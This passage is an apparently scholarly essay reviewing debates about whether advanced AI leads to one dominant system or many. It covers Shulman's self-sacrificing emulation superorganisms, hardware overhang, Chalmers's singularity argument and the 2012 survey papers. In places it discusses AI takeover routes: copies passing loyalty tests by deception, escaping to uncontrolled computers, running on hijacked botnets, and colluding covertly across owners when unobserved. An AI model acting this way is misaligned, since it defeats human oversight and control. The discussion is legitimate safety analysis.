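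A singleton could prevent this by taxing away a tenth of the all-work lineage's resources, so that both lineages grew at the same rate. A national government could do the same at home, but untaxed lineages abroad would outgrow the ones it protected. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy would solve the problem. However, there is a risk that an authority strong enough to protect play and friendship from competition could also abolish them.

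Whether anyone needs this remedy depends partly on property rights. The leisured lineage in the example hasn't shrunk, and is far richer than when it started. Hanson expected people who declined to copy themselves to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage", which he did not consider a catastrophe. It would become one if the larger lineages could take the smaller ones' property, or make energy and space too expensive for them.

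Bostrom was also looking further ahead than Hanson, who said that his own forecasts might no longer hold once people could modify minds substantially, merge copies or split off parts of them. Replacing a mind module by module requires those abilities, so Hanson's familiar, gossiping workers might belong to an early stage of Bostrom's scenario.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) accepted Hanson's account of the labour market and argued that the emulations that did best in it would belong to groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He called these groups superorganisms, a word biologists use for colonies of social insects. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later used the phrase "copy clan" for a similar idea. In a talk of January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the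 values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman made the same argument about intelligent programs in general.

The sacrifice is mostly accepting deletion. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how tired, distracted or bored they are. An employer could save an emulation's state when it is at its best. Whenever a short task came up, the employer would start a copy from that state, have it do the task and then delete it to free the computer for the next copy. For a task that takes preparation, the emulation would study first, and the employer would save a new state afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for any task that takes less than about an hour, but emulations that cared about their own survival would rather escape than be deleted.

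If the method tripled output in the invented example, a superorganism could do one lawyer's yearly work with $1,650 of computing. Competition between superorganisms would push the price of that work towards $1,650. An individualist who still needed $4,950 to keep running could no longer earn that much.

Shulman expected larger gains from experiments. A superorganism could teach a million copies of one mind by different methods, delete all but those that did best, and start again from them. It could also try software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most of these would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and the superorganism would make further copies only of the minds that improved. Some discoveries would work only on the mind they came from. This weakens Hanson's 2008 argument that innovations leak to competitors, because a rival could steal such a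 discovery and still have no use for it.

Shulman gave several reasons why an emulation might accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, whether or not the survivor is strictly the same person. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman noted that the question covers a person's successor, not a "sibling" copied from the same ancestor. But he thought other motives could also lead an emulation to accept deletion. A soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

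Deletion also helps the group trust its copies. The group could put one saved state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspect its software directly. Every copy would start with the loyalties the tests had found, and the group would delete each copy before experience could change them. In the invented example, members who cared only about the group's total income would not want to make secret copies, so their family could keep its $9.4 billion without going to court. Shulman thought this would matter a great deal, because pirated workers would be worth far more than any pirated software today.

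### From many groups to one authority

Several superorganisms could share a market indefinitely, so Shulman's argument that a single power could emerge also relied on competition between countries. A government might forbid self-sacrificing emulations, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed such emulations could soon have most of the world's economic and military strength, and might then disarm the others.

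A superorganism might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individualists. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. Individualists who attacked would each face a 90% chance of death, but for superorganisms the losses would be no worse than ordinary deletion, since the survivors could fill new computers with copies.

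The difference is smaller if the individualists keep backups in a safe place. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that a soldier with a recent backup needn't fear death, and he saw no clear military consequences beyond cheaper labour. If someone cares only about her own future but counts a restored backup as herself, she would lose only her most recent memories by dying. Willingness to attack would then depend less on loyalty to a group than on where people kept their backups. Shulman considered only a war in which just one side was made up of superorganisms. If both sides were, each would have reason to fear a surprise attack, and therefore to strike first.

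Shulman's other route to a single authority is a treaty. Countries that distrust each other often can't agree to limit dangerous technology because they won't let each other's inspectors see their secrets. He proposed joint inspection teams containing copies from each superorganism in the agreement. They would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and each member could independently warn the outside world of a violation. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a coded message. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state so they couldn't take military secrets home. If enough superorganisms joined, the result would be a global singleton.

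The reason to join would be to escape competition. Under competition, a group that fell behind might be unable to pay for its computers, so each group would have to adopt every change that raised output, even one that might alter its values or drive its members mad. Shulman also cited the wasteful race for space that Hanson had described. He thought superorganisms would try to set up a singleton before they dispersed into space, because it might be impossible afterward.

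Such an agreement would suit groups of roughly equal strength. A superorganism that expected to dominate everyone else within a few months would gain little by signing, and if growth were as fast as Shulman assumed, groups might not stay equal for long. Each side would also have to trust that the other's copies hadn't learned to pass the tests by deception.

Inside one country, an army and police force of identical copies, perhaps one for every other resident, could enforce almost anything. Shulman's examples included a liberal democratic constitution and "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He therefore concluded that superorganisms increase the danger of a singleton with bad values while reducing the danger from unrestrained competition. He advised choosing, testing and educating the earliest emulations with great care, because a later world authority might descend from them.

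### Spare hardware

The size of the first population of copies would depend on how many computers are available when the first working mind appears. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a paper for a conference in Munich, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined what happens if hardware is ready long before software. Anders Sandberg, a researcher in Oxford, summarised the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*.

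Shulman and Sandberg began with a common prediction that computers as powerful as a human brain will become cheap by about 2040, human-level AI will follow within 30 years, and an intelligence explosion will come next. Critics mostly doubted that cheap hardware would lead to the right software, and Shulman and Sandberg found some support for these doubts. Computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because people need the results of one experiment to plan the next. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

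But slow software development makes the eventual arrival of human-level AI more sudden. If a project gets human-level AI as soon as the largest computers can run it, there is little computing power left for a second copy, and the number of copies grows only as fast as the hardware. If the software comes much later, the project has what Sandberg called a "hardware overhang", and can run many copies at once, or faster or larger versions. For illustration, if the same money buys twice as much computing every two years, a 20-year delay turns one copy into 1,024, and a 40-year delay turns it into about a million. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth intelligence explosion.

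This doesn't follow if the software arrives in stages. Programs that were almost good enough could use the growing hardware for years beforehand, so the last step would add little. The first human-level program might also be so inefficient that it needed every computer its makers could get.

The argument applies to emulations too, if brain science rather than computing power is the last obstacle. Hanson had made a similar argument in 1994, warning that a delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal, because the earliest emulations would start on cheaper computers and might fill nearly every kind of job before others arrived.

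Sandberg expected a late breakthrough to create strong first-mover advantages and to tempt projects into compromising on safety. Yet the spare computers would belong to many owners. A project with a thousandth of them could start with only a thousandth of the possible copies, and if other owners got the software within days, they could start populations of their own. Hardware overhang makes a large population possible immediately, but whether one project controls it depends on how well the project can keep its software secret and how it could get more computers, both issues in the 2008 blog debate.

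### From a shared origin to joint action

Even if every copy came from one brain and one project owned them all, they might not act together, because selfish copies would each want things for themselves.

Shulman's answer was that an emulation about to split into copies has a reason to make them care about each other as much as about themselves, even if it cares only about its own future selves. Suppose A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both. Later, B can gain 10 units of some benefit by making C lose 30 (figures invented). A selfish B would do it, but A would see the result as a loss of 20.

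That gives A a motive, but A would still need a way to change its own values before copying, or those of B and C afterwards, possibly against their will. Shulman hoped that the experiments on education would provide one. If they failed, investors could still select people who were already unusually devoted to a cause, though these might not be the best workers.

Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, objecting that deleting copies to keep their values fixed would also throw away what they had learned. A lawyer who has served one client for three years knows things that a fresh copy doesn't, and there may be no way to merge her knowledge with that of a copy who spent the same years in court. A group could use the one mind that is best on average, but that mind might be much worse at each task than a specialist. Shulman had allowed for saving new states after training,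 but a group with a thousand specialists would have to test the loyalty of a thousand different minds and would lose much of the advantage of testing one mind once.

Hanson added that even agents with perfectly matching values may coordinate poorly. Two copies of a general who want the same victory can still order opposite movements if they have different reports from the front. They still need a way to communicate and a rule about whose orders count. He also noted that a single brain is more unified than a family, and a team or firm is more unified than a nation. He accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would cooperate somewhat more easily. He thought this would make organisations somewhat larger than today's at most, and he saw no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

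He also thought that contracts could provide most of the gains Shulman described. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for itself. Investors would have to look for people who would peacefully keep such a bargain, but that is a much weaker requirement than devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by strangers, and applying the same rights among copies would cost little more.

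This reply is strong where courts work, but weaker for Shulman's treaties and wars, where no court has authority over both sides. Hanson's examples of brains, firms and nations are also limited evidence about groups that can copy a tested person and return one to an earlier state, because they come from a world where nobody can do either. However, Shulman had no evidence of his own about how quickly copies' values would change.

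How much loyalty a group needs depends on what a disloyal member can do. Suppose a superorganism has a million members at any time and replaces them all every day. If only one copy in 100,000 turns against the group before being deleted, there are still ten traitors a day. They may achieve very little before deletion if the group controls every computer they could run on. But a traitor that reaches a computer outside the group's control can copy itself, and every copy would start out disloyal to the group.

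## Chalmers's 2010 paper and its remarks on populations of AIs

Chalmers and Shulman both finished their papers in 2010, and Chalmers thanked Shulman for comments on *The Singularity*. Shulman asked who would gain control once digital minds existed, while Chalmers asked whether superintelligence would ever exist and what people could do to make the outcome a good one. Chalmers discussed the number of superintelligent systems only incidentally, in footnotes, examples and one short passage about obstacles.

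### What the argument counts

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" to mean artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean superintelligence. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless there is a "defeater", which is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention.

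Chalmers concludes that "There will be AI++", with no "an" before the noun. In a footnote, he explains that he uses "AI" in several ways, including as a mass term, like "water" or "rice". His conclusion is therefore true whether there is one AI++ or a billion.

Chalmers's argument, like Good's, leaves open how many AIs there would be. Chalmers called the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator "AI₀". Each later AI in the series is created by a member of the previous generation and is more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed amount. Each machine could build one successor or many, and Chalmers allowed for such branching. When he considered whether growing design ability would also produce happier systems, he suggested that these might appear in "a line of offshoots" from the main series.

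Numbers do matter to one premise, that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can design something better than its creator could. In his formal version, Chalmers writes "Let AI₀ be us", which treats humans collectively as one system. A single AI₁ might design slightly better than any one person but worse than the thousands of people who built it. The series could then stall unless there were many copies of AI₁ or it ran much faster than a human brain. Requiring AI₁ to outdo the whole human community from the start removes this problem but makes it harder to argue that people will soon build it.

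Chalmers came close to this point when he discussed emulations. He doubted that making emulations more accurate would lead to AI+, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. But he thought that emulated brains running on faster hardware or "in large clusters" might create AI+ much sooner than people could.

### Ten thousand duplicates

Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster computers. In a footnote, he added a "population explosion", a rapid rise in the number of artificial AI researchers, and credited the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with discussing it. Chalmers did not develop the idea there, but Solomonoff had done so in some detail.

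Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from one machine that solves problems about as well as a human in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Training this machine would be very expensive, but its owners could then copy it cheaply. Solomonoff thought people could build ten thousand copies in not much more than ten years. Together, the copies would have roughly the capacity of the world's computer scientists.

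He then assumed that the price of computing halves every four years with a research community of the original size, and every two years with one twice as large. Let *c* be the size of the community, human and artificial, with 1 as its starting value. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the yearly spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c, where A = (ln 2)/4

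More researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money then pays for even more researchers. If the yearly budget is a tenth of the cost, at the starting price, of matching the original community, *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that point, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

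Solomonoff's equations add up total capacity, so they give the same result for ten thousand separate machines as for one machine ten thousand times as large. They also leave out who owns the machines and whether the machines agree. Like Good, Solomonoff found an economic reason for many machines to become one. He wrote in an afterthought that one large machine would be far more productive, because two scientists who work independently produce about twice as much as one, while the parts of a single machine could share everything they know in full detail.

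### An eager AI+ and its rivals

Chalmers thought that the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might decide against building successors, perhaps because they saw that successors were not in their interests. He then considered the reply that a singularity would need only one AI+ that greatly values creating more intelligent systems.

Chalmers answered that this may well be right if the eager system is the first AI+. If it comes later, it may be "subject to controls from other AI+", and those controls could block the path to AI++. This is his most important remark about the number of AIs, because it means that other AIs could be the reason superintelligence never arrives.

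Having more AI+ systems also makes it more likely that at least one will want a successor. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 90% chance of not wanting one. If their motives are independent, the chance that none wants a successor is 35% with ten systems and about half a percent with fifty. Copies of one system would change the odds much less, because they would tend to want the same thing. In a large and varied population, reluctance alone is therefore unlikely to prevent AI++, and the result depends on whether the reluctant systems can stop the others.

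To block the path permanently, a group of AIs would need to keep watch indefinitely, as Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would. A group that could do this would nearly be a singleton, even if its members disagreed about everything else.

Being first might not be enough for the eager system either. Chalmers thought it reasonable to expect AI++ within years of AI+, and noted that some people expected it within days. As in the 2008 debate, the value of a lead depends on speed. A week's lead is enough if the eager system needs three days to reach AI++, but not if it needs three years. Chalmers left this open, saying that the answer depended on the motives and abilities of future systems, which are hard to predict.

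### Rival states and copies of one person

In another footnote, Chalmers reported a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the American government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it wouldn't, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Chalmers thought an AI arms race might follow once governments understood what was at stake. He wrote that, for the US government, Chinese AI+ would be far riskier than American AI+.

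A race of this kind could leave one power if the winner uses its lead to disarm the loser, or two AI+ systems with hostile owners if both sides finish within a few months of each other. Chalmers lists "an arms race of warring machines" among the dangers of a singularity in his introduction, so he considered the second outcome at least briefly. He also acknowledged that financial, intellectual or military competition might lead people to ignore the safety measures he proposed, but he largely set this practical problem aside.

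Chalmers described a population of AIs most clearly in discussing "human-based AI", meaning emulations and enhanced humans. He expected these to have the same basic values as the people they came from, though their circumstances would change other values. An emulation that wants to survive, for example, might come to care more about emulations than about biological humans. The differences would grow if designers made several emulations of one person or adjusted an emulation's values afterwards. He still thought this world could conform broadly to human values and might be less risky than one with unfamiliar machines.

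One of Chalmers's examples about personal identity also shows what copies of one person might quarrel over. Technicians upload a man called Dave without destroying his brain, which leaves a biological Dave and a digital one. Chalmers wanted to know whether Dave survives as the upload. He thought it natural to say that only the biological Dave has a right to Dave's possessions and friends, though he allowed that people might someday count both equally as Dave. The two Daves could also quarrel over property, because both love the same people and want the same house.

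Chalmers's preferred future also included many superintelligent systems. He saw four possibilities for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He favoured integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, probably by uploading and then enhancing their minds. If a thousand people did this, there would be a thousand superintelligent systems with different histories and, most likely, different aims.

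### One system with the wrong values

In discussing which values designers should give machines, Chalmers reasoned mainly about a single line of AIs, each creating the next. He argued that systems that value scientific progress will naturally create successors that value it too, and that in a world with AI++ the outcome may depend largely on "what an AI++ values". He warned that if there is ever "a powerful AI+ or AI++ with the wrong value system", people can expect disaster by their own standards. He wrote that humans can't expect to survive in the long run even if the system values science and is merely neutral about human existence.

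Whether this follows depends partly on what "powerful" means. If it means stronger than everything that might oppose the system, the warning is convincing, but one system is then already dominant. If it only means more intelligent than any human, which is true of every AI+, the warning needs a further premise about the other AIs.

Suppose there are a hundred AI+ systems of about equal strength, and one has the wrong values.

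| The other 99 systems | Does disaster follow? |
| --- | --- |
| Value human survival and can stop the one in time | Probably not |
| Value human survival but can't stop it in time | Yes, if the one tries to cause it |
| Value human survival but would sooner make a deal than fight | It depends on what they concede |
| Are indifferent to humans | Probably, even without the one |

One bad system is enough to cause disaster only if the others are unable or unwilling to protect humans. Chalmers mentions the extreme case of a "singularity bomb", an AI+ whose main goal is to destroy the planet and whose next goal is to create more intelligent systems with the same goals. Ninety-nine equally capable opponents might be unable to stop it if destroying a planet is much easier than protecting one.

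Whether the others are willing depends on how their designers made them. Rivals are most useful as a check when their makers' mistakes are unrelated. If a hundred laboratories use the same flawed training method, all hundred systems may have the wrong values, and having many of them gives no protection. A population of systems that had evolved by competing to reproduce would also be a poor safeguard, since in Chalmers's view such systems were not especially likely to defer to humans.

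Chalmers's claim about neutral systems is easier to defend, though for a reason he didn't give. A system that spends nothing on humans would outgrow the rest, just as a lineage of emulations that always works would outgrow one that takes time off. If it starts with 1% of all resources and the other 99 systems each spend a tenth of theirs on humans (these percentages are also invented), it will own half of everything after doubling about 66 times. That takes five and a half years at one doubling a month, or about a thousand years at one every 15 years. It could do this without attacking anyone, though the others could tax it if they were able to act together.

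Chalmers also wrote that if superintelligent systems share human values, they will presumably be able to make the world conform to those values. This is plausible if all of the systems share them, but if only half do, their ability to shape the world depends on the other half. Chalmers's warning about a single bad system implies that such a mixed world ends badly, but he gave no argument that the bad systems would prevail over the good ones.

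Rivals might make it harder for an AI+ to get its successor's values right. Chalmers imagined a crisis in which saving the world requires a powerful successor immediately, with no time to perfect its values. An AI+ that expected a rival to overtake it within a week could be in a similar position, and might build a successor it didn't fully trust because waiting seemed more dangerous.

Chalmers summarised his advice in seven maxims. Designers should begin with human-based AI if possible, and otherwise give machines human-friendly values. They should make the first AIs averse to creating successors, and go slowly. They should build AI in virtual worlds, leave no way out, and let in as little information as they can.

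None of Chalmers's maxims concerns how AIs relate to one another. Yet his point about controls from other AI+ suggests some possible advice, such as not letting one untested system get far ahead of the rest, or having several independently built systems watch one another. Following such advice would carry risk, since every additional project is another chance to build a singularity bomb. Chalmers did not weigh this risk against the protection that rivals might provide.

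### Hundreds of minds as one being

Chalmers returned to populations in his 2012 reply to commentators. One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, allowed that there might be AI+ but saw little reason to think AI++ was possible. He suggested that each generation might improve on the last by less, so that intelligence approached a limit. Chalmers replied that it would be surprising if evolution had come close to the limit, and that even if it had, "speed and population explosions alone" might produce something very close to AI++.

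Chalmers gave the example of a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He wrote that such a being would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs, if not as far as humans are above mice. The gap would be larger still if hundreds of AI+ took the place of the geniuses.

Five years is about 158 million seconds, so each of these minds would have to think about that many times as fast as a person. Much of the actual project was building reactors and separating uranium, which fast thinking speeds up far less, so such a being could design a bomb in a second but couldn't build one in that time.

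In 2010 Chalmers had stipulated that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, which may be why he now claimed only that the being would be "close to" AI++. He also agreed with Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Whether the being qualified as AI++ would make little difference to someone facing the hundreds of minds.

Whether hundreds of AI+ systems acted together would make a large difference. The Manhattan Project's scientists had a common employer and mostly a common enemy, but one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. Hundreds of AI+ systems could include many like him. By calling them "a being", Chalmers assumed that they would cooperate at least as well as the scientists did. That is reasonable for copies that one project has tested and controls, as in Shulman's superorganisms, but much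 less so for systems from competing laboratories. The assumption does little harm to McDermott's question about how much intelligence is possible, but it leaves out most of what would determine who controls the result.

The reply also contains a remark that fits badly with Chalmers's 2010 warning. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had argued that people should never release an AI from confinement, even if it seems benign. Chalmers thought that someone would probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it was "presumably better if the first unconfined AI+ is benign". He didn't say why. One possible reason is that the first system could restrain harmful ones that came after it. But if it could, a powerful system with the wrong values that appeared later would not necessarily be disastrous.

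Chalmers recognized in both papers that the order in which AIs arrive could matter, and in 2010 he stated clearly that some could hold others back. His practical advice was still mostly about values. He thought Goertzel's proposal for a machine that would block further AI+ projects deserved serious thought, but he feared that a less restrained rival would outpace it. He told Hanson that laws and contracts would protect humans only if the machines' values fell within an appropriate range. He never asked how many independent AIs people should want, or how much power each should have over the others.

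## What the survey papers assumed about the first superintelligence, 2012

Chalmers never asked how many independent AIs people should want, and neither did most of the writers who surveyed the subject in 2012. They wanted to explain to academic readers why superintelligence might come and why it might be dangerous, and some said they were leaving out the number of systems. But they had to assume some number of systems to describe the consequences, and that assumption changed with the topic.

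The main example is *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a chapter in the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses* by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). It argues that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion will produce vastly superhuman AI. It also argues that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

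### A question left for later

Muehlhauser and Salamon noted a debate about how fast and how local a takeoff would be, and about whether it would end in a stable equilibrium among several superintelligences or in a singleton. They declined to discuss either issue.

Leaving out the question of one AI or many does little harm to their first two claims, which, like Good's and Chalmers's arguments, don't depend on how many machines there are. The third claim is harder to separate from the question. People might control a single AI by giving it the right goals. Controlling a thousand AIs from competing laboratories would also require agreements among the laboratories, or some way for the good systems to restrain the bad ones.

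In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), which Springer printed as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", Muehlhauser and Helm discussed how hard it is to describe human values precisely enough for a machine. They were just as open about speaking of a single AI, which they explained in a footnote was "for simplicity". They granted that several AIs might go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time and compete for resources for years or decades. They thought the consequences might be even harder to predict than those of a singleton, but said they had no space to examine them.

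A simplification is safe if the conclusions hold without it, but Muehlhauser and Helm didn't check whether theirs did. People would also have to live through a decade of competition, which would be a very long time in a fast-growing economy (120 doublings if it doubled every month). The same footnote excludes emulations.

In the introduction to the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues described one version of the singularity as the emergence of "artificial superintelligent agents". The plural leaves open whether these would be rivals, copies, or successive generations of one machine.

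### Where the surveys have one winner

Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that the race to build AI "may even be" winner-take-all, and that a Friendly AI with enough lead time could permanently prevent unsafe AIs. This role is close to the one Goertzel would give his "AI Nanny". Like Yudkowsky, they assumed a first-mover effect.

How hopeful the Friendly AI project looks depends heavily on this assumption. As an invented example, suppose that 200 laboratories eventually build superintelligent AIs, and each laboratory has an independent 1% chance of making a fatal mistake. If a safe first AI could stop the other 199, the total risk would be 1%. If no AI could stop any other, the chance of at least one fatal mistake would be 87%, and improving one laboratory's methods would hardly change it.

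In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, Muehlhauser invited readers to comment online before the chapter appeared. One objected to a sentence about having only one chance to implement AI safely, pointing out that people had already failed at this a million times and were still here. The sentence seemed to mean that one terminal failure is enough to end humanity. The correction matters to the question of one AI or many because that is true however many AIs there are, while one success is enough only if a single AI becomes dominant.

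Two other readers discussed what it would mean for one AI to be the most powerful. The first proposed a test in which two agents with incompatible goals share a world, and the one whose goal reliably comes about has more power. This reader thought that power, defined this way, determines who ends up ruling the world. The second answered that A might beat B, B might beat C, and C might beat A, as can happen among predators. Then no agent would be the strongest, and each would have a reason to keep alive the one that threatens its enemy. Muehlhauser and Salamon's winner-take-all race assumes that the leader is ahead in whatever decides a conflict, which is more plausible for a very large lead than for a small one.

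Muehlhauser and Helm assumed a single dominant agent in their main thought experiment. An unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time, even against its own earlier desires. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as told. If you choose the theory that only pleasure matters, the genie will fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience it can have.

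The comparison with AI rests on two properties of the genie, its unprecedented power and its literal obedience to instructions. But the story also depends on there being only one genie. If an equally powerful genie arrived with a different moral theory, neither could enforce its principles everywhere, and they would have to fight or divide the universe between them. Both would still follow instructions literally, so people would still have good reason to worry about the instructions they had given, but they might no longer have to worry that a single mistake would ruin everything.

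Muehlhauser and Helm's proposed solution was also for one machine. They recommended research on giving an AI the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. Their example was Yudkowsky's suggestion to program the world's first self-improving AI to follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", the wishes people would share under such conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that different people's values would converge to some degree. For example, two believers in different gods might want more similar things if both learned that neither god exists. The paper lists whose values to use, and how far values would converge, among the unsolved problems.

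These problems are especially hard when there is only one AI, because its goal system has to settle every human disagreement in advance. Muehlhauser and Helm recognised that satisfying one person can leave another worse off, and feared that an AI built to satisfy human desires might rewire everyone to want something easier, such as lying on the ground. If different groups had their own AIs, the AIs would have to bargain or fight over these disagreements, which might turn out better or worse than a settlement written by one team of programmers.

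### Where they have many

Muehlhauser and Salamon described a world of many digital minds when they listed the advantages AIs would have over people. They expected the population of these minds to grow until it filled the available hardware, and thought it might soon outnumber people. If its work divides into parallel tasks, a copy clan (a set of copies or near-copies of a mind) whose pay rises a hundredfold can buy a hundred times as many working hours in a day, which a person can't do.

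They also cautioned against taking the "self" in "self-improvement" too literally. An AI might edit its own code, or it might create new AIs that run independently. Several AIs, perhaps including emulations, might also design the next generation together, in which case there could be many machines at both the start and the end of the process.

Their definition of intelligence fits awkwardly with such a population. They defined it as an agent's power to achieve its goals across many fields, divided by the resources it uses. A thousand copies on a thousand computers have up to a thousand times the power of one copy, but they also use a thousand times the resources, so by this definition they are no more intelligent than one. One of Muehlhauser's readers similarly objected that some of the advantages listed in the draft would increase an AI's power without increasing its intelligence. A large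 enough population of AIs might therefore become stronger than humanity even if none of them was superintelligent.

Software also makes it unclear what counts as one agent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) suggested that advanced software agents might swap memories, download skills and radically change their personalities. A population of them might work more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate people. For some purposes, he thought, it would make more sense to distinguish agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that count, a million programs with the same final value are one agent, and a program that replaces its final value becomes a different agent.

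### The AI that earns 10% more

Muehlhauser and Salamon gave an example that looks like a takeover but need not be one. An AI that becomes 10% better than the others at earning money per dollar of rented hardware can replace them on all the hardware, so that every copy is 10% more efficient. When a person learns something, by contrast, only that person gets better at the job.

An invented market shows how this might happen. Clients spend $1 million an hour on digital work, at $1 a unit. Operators run the work on a million computers, which they rent for $1 an hour each. The AI on each computer finishes one unit an hour, so the operators break even. Then a new AI appears that finishes 1.1 units an hour. The first few operators to switch take in $1.10 an hour per computer, a 10-cent profit. As others switch, the supply of work grows and the price falls, until a million copies of the new AI finish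 1.1 million units an hour, which sell for 91 cents each. An operator who kept the old AI would now earn 91 cents an hour on a computer that costs $1, so the old AI disappears. Operators of the new AI break even, and clients get 10% more work for the same money.

Muehlhauser and Salamon were right that a small advantage can be enough to replace a whole population, but they didn't specify who would replace it. That determines whether the result is one agent or many.

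| How the new AI spreads | Who decides what the million copies do |
| --- | --- |
| Its developer rents all the computers | The developer, if the AI obeys |
| Its developer licenses it to the existing operators | Each operator, for that operator's copies |
| Competitors copy it without permission | Each competitor, for that competitor's copies |
| The AI rents all the computers for a goal that every copy shares | The AI |

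The developer has an obvious reason to sell licences, since they bring in money without the cost of renting a million computers. The market would then have one design but as many competing interests as before. Two rival banks, for example, could use copies of the same AI to bid against each other.

People might not be able to tell this situation from a takeover, though. If every copy secretly had the same final goal, the copies at the two banks could cooperate whenever their owners weren't watching. There would be only one agent, even though the contracts listed a thousand owners.

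The example is also weak evidence that anyone would keep a lead. With these figures, an AI that is only 1% better replaces its predecessor, because an operator who keeps the old one loses about a cent an hour. The developer of the old AI still has its software and staff, and may produce something better next month. Winning every rental contract is much easier than defeating a rival that can fight back.

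Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that the lead could be larger because a copy clan, or whoever controls it, could invest its gains in further AI development, compounding its initial advantages. How much this helps depends on how fast its rivals improve. A leader that improves by 10% every round needs 76 rounds to become twice as good as rivals that improve by 9%, but only eight if they can't improve at all. Compounding therefore produces a winner quickly only when something keeps the others from improving too, which is close to what Hanson had asked Yudkowsky to explain in 2008.

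### How well copies would cooperate

A million copies of an AI with different owners might still act as one if they cared more about each other's success than their owners'. Sotala (2012) explained in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* why such cooperation could be a large advantage over humans.

Sotala estimated how many copies of itself a digital mind could run on hijacked computers. In one study he cited, the largest networks of hijacked computers had 350,000 machines. The distributed computing project Folding@home was getting about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second from 290,000 volunteers. If future personal computers are a hundred times as powerful, and a mind needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, a network of 350,000 machines could run about 12,000 copies. Sotala called this estimate relatively conservative because it assumes that a digital mind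 would be no better at breaking into computers than the best human criminals.

How much 12,000 copies could achieve depends on how well they work together. Sotala cited the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that large groups of selfish people struggle to provide things that benefit everyone in the group. For example, each copy might be able to spend one unit of effort on something that brings the group 100 units, shared equally. A selfish copy would get back less than a hundredth of a unit, so it wouldn't make the effort. A copy that wanted to maximize the group's total would.

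Sotala thought designers might build minds without any self-interest, particularly if there were many copies and losing one wouldn't threaten their overall purpose. Identical copies with a shared goal system could cooperate perfectly, losing nothing to cheating or to the effort of preventing it. He was less sure about emulations. They might turn into one of Shulman's superorganisms, or they might cooperate no better than people do now. In the second case, they would control a lot of wealth as a group but would each be poor, and he thought being easy to copy might then be a disadvantage.

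Copies that agree perfectly about goals still have to decide who does what. One of Muehlhauser's readers imagined copies researching a subject together. Each copy takes one page of search results, then follows up the most interesting references. But the copies find the same references interesting, so they duplicate more work than a group of different people would. If a hundred researchers each picked one of a hundred equally promising papers at random, together they would read about 63 of them. A hundred copies that used the same reasoning and had no way to divide the list would all read the same paper.

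A shared list of who is reading what would fix that, but the same reader raised a harder problem. Copies agree about which ideas aren't worth pursuing, so "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics". The reader expected copying to bring very good short-term gains, but doubted that such a group would dominate the rest of humanity in science. If this is right, a clan that has taken over all the hardware has a reason to keep some different minds running. It could edit some copies to think differently, though it would have to check that they still shared its goals.

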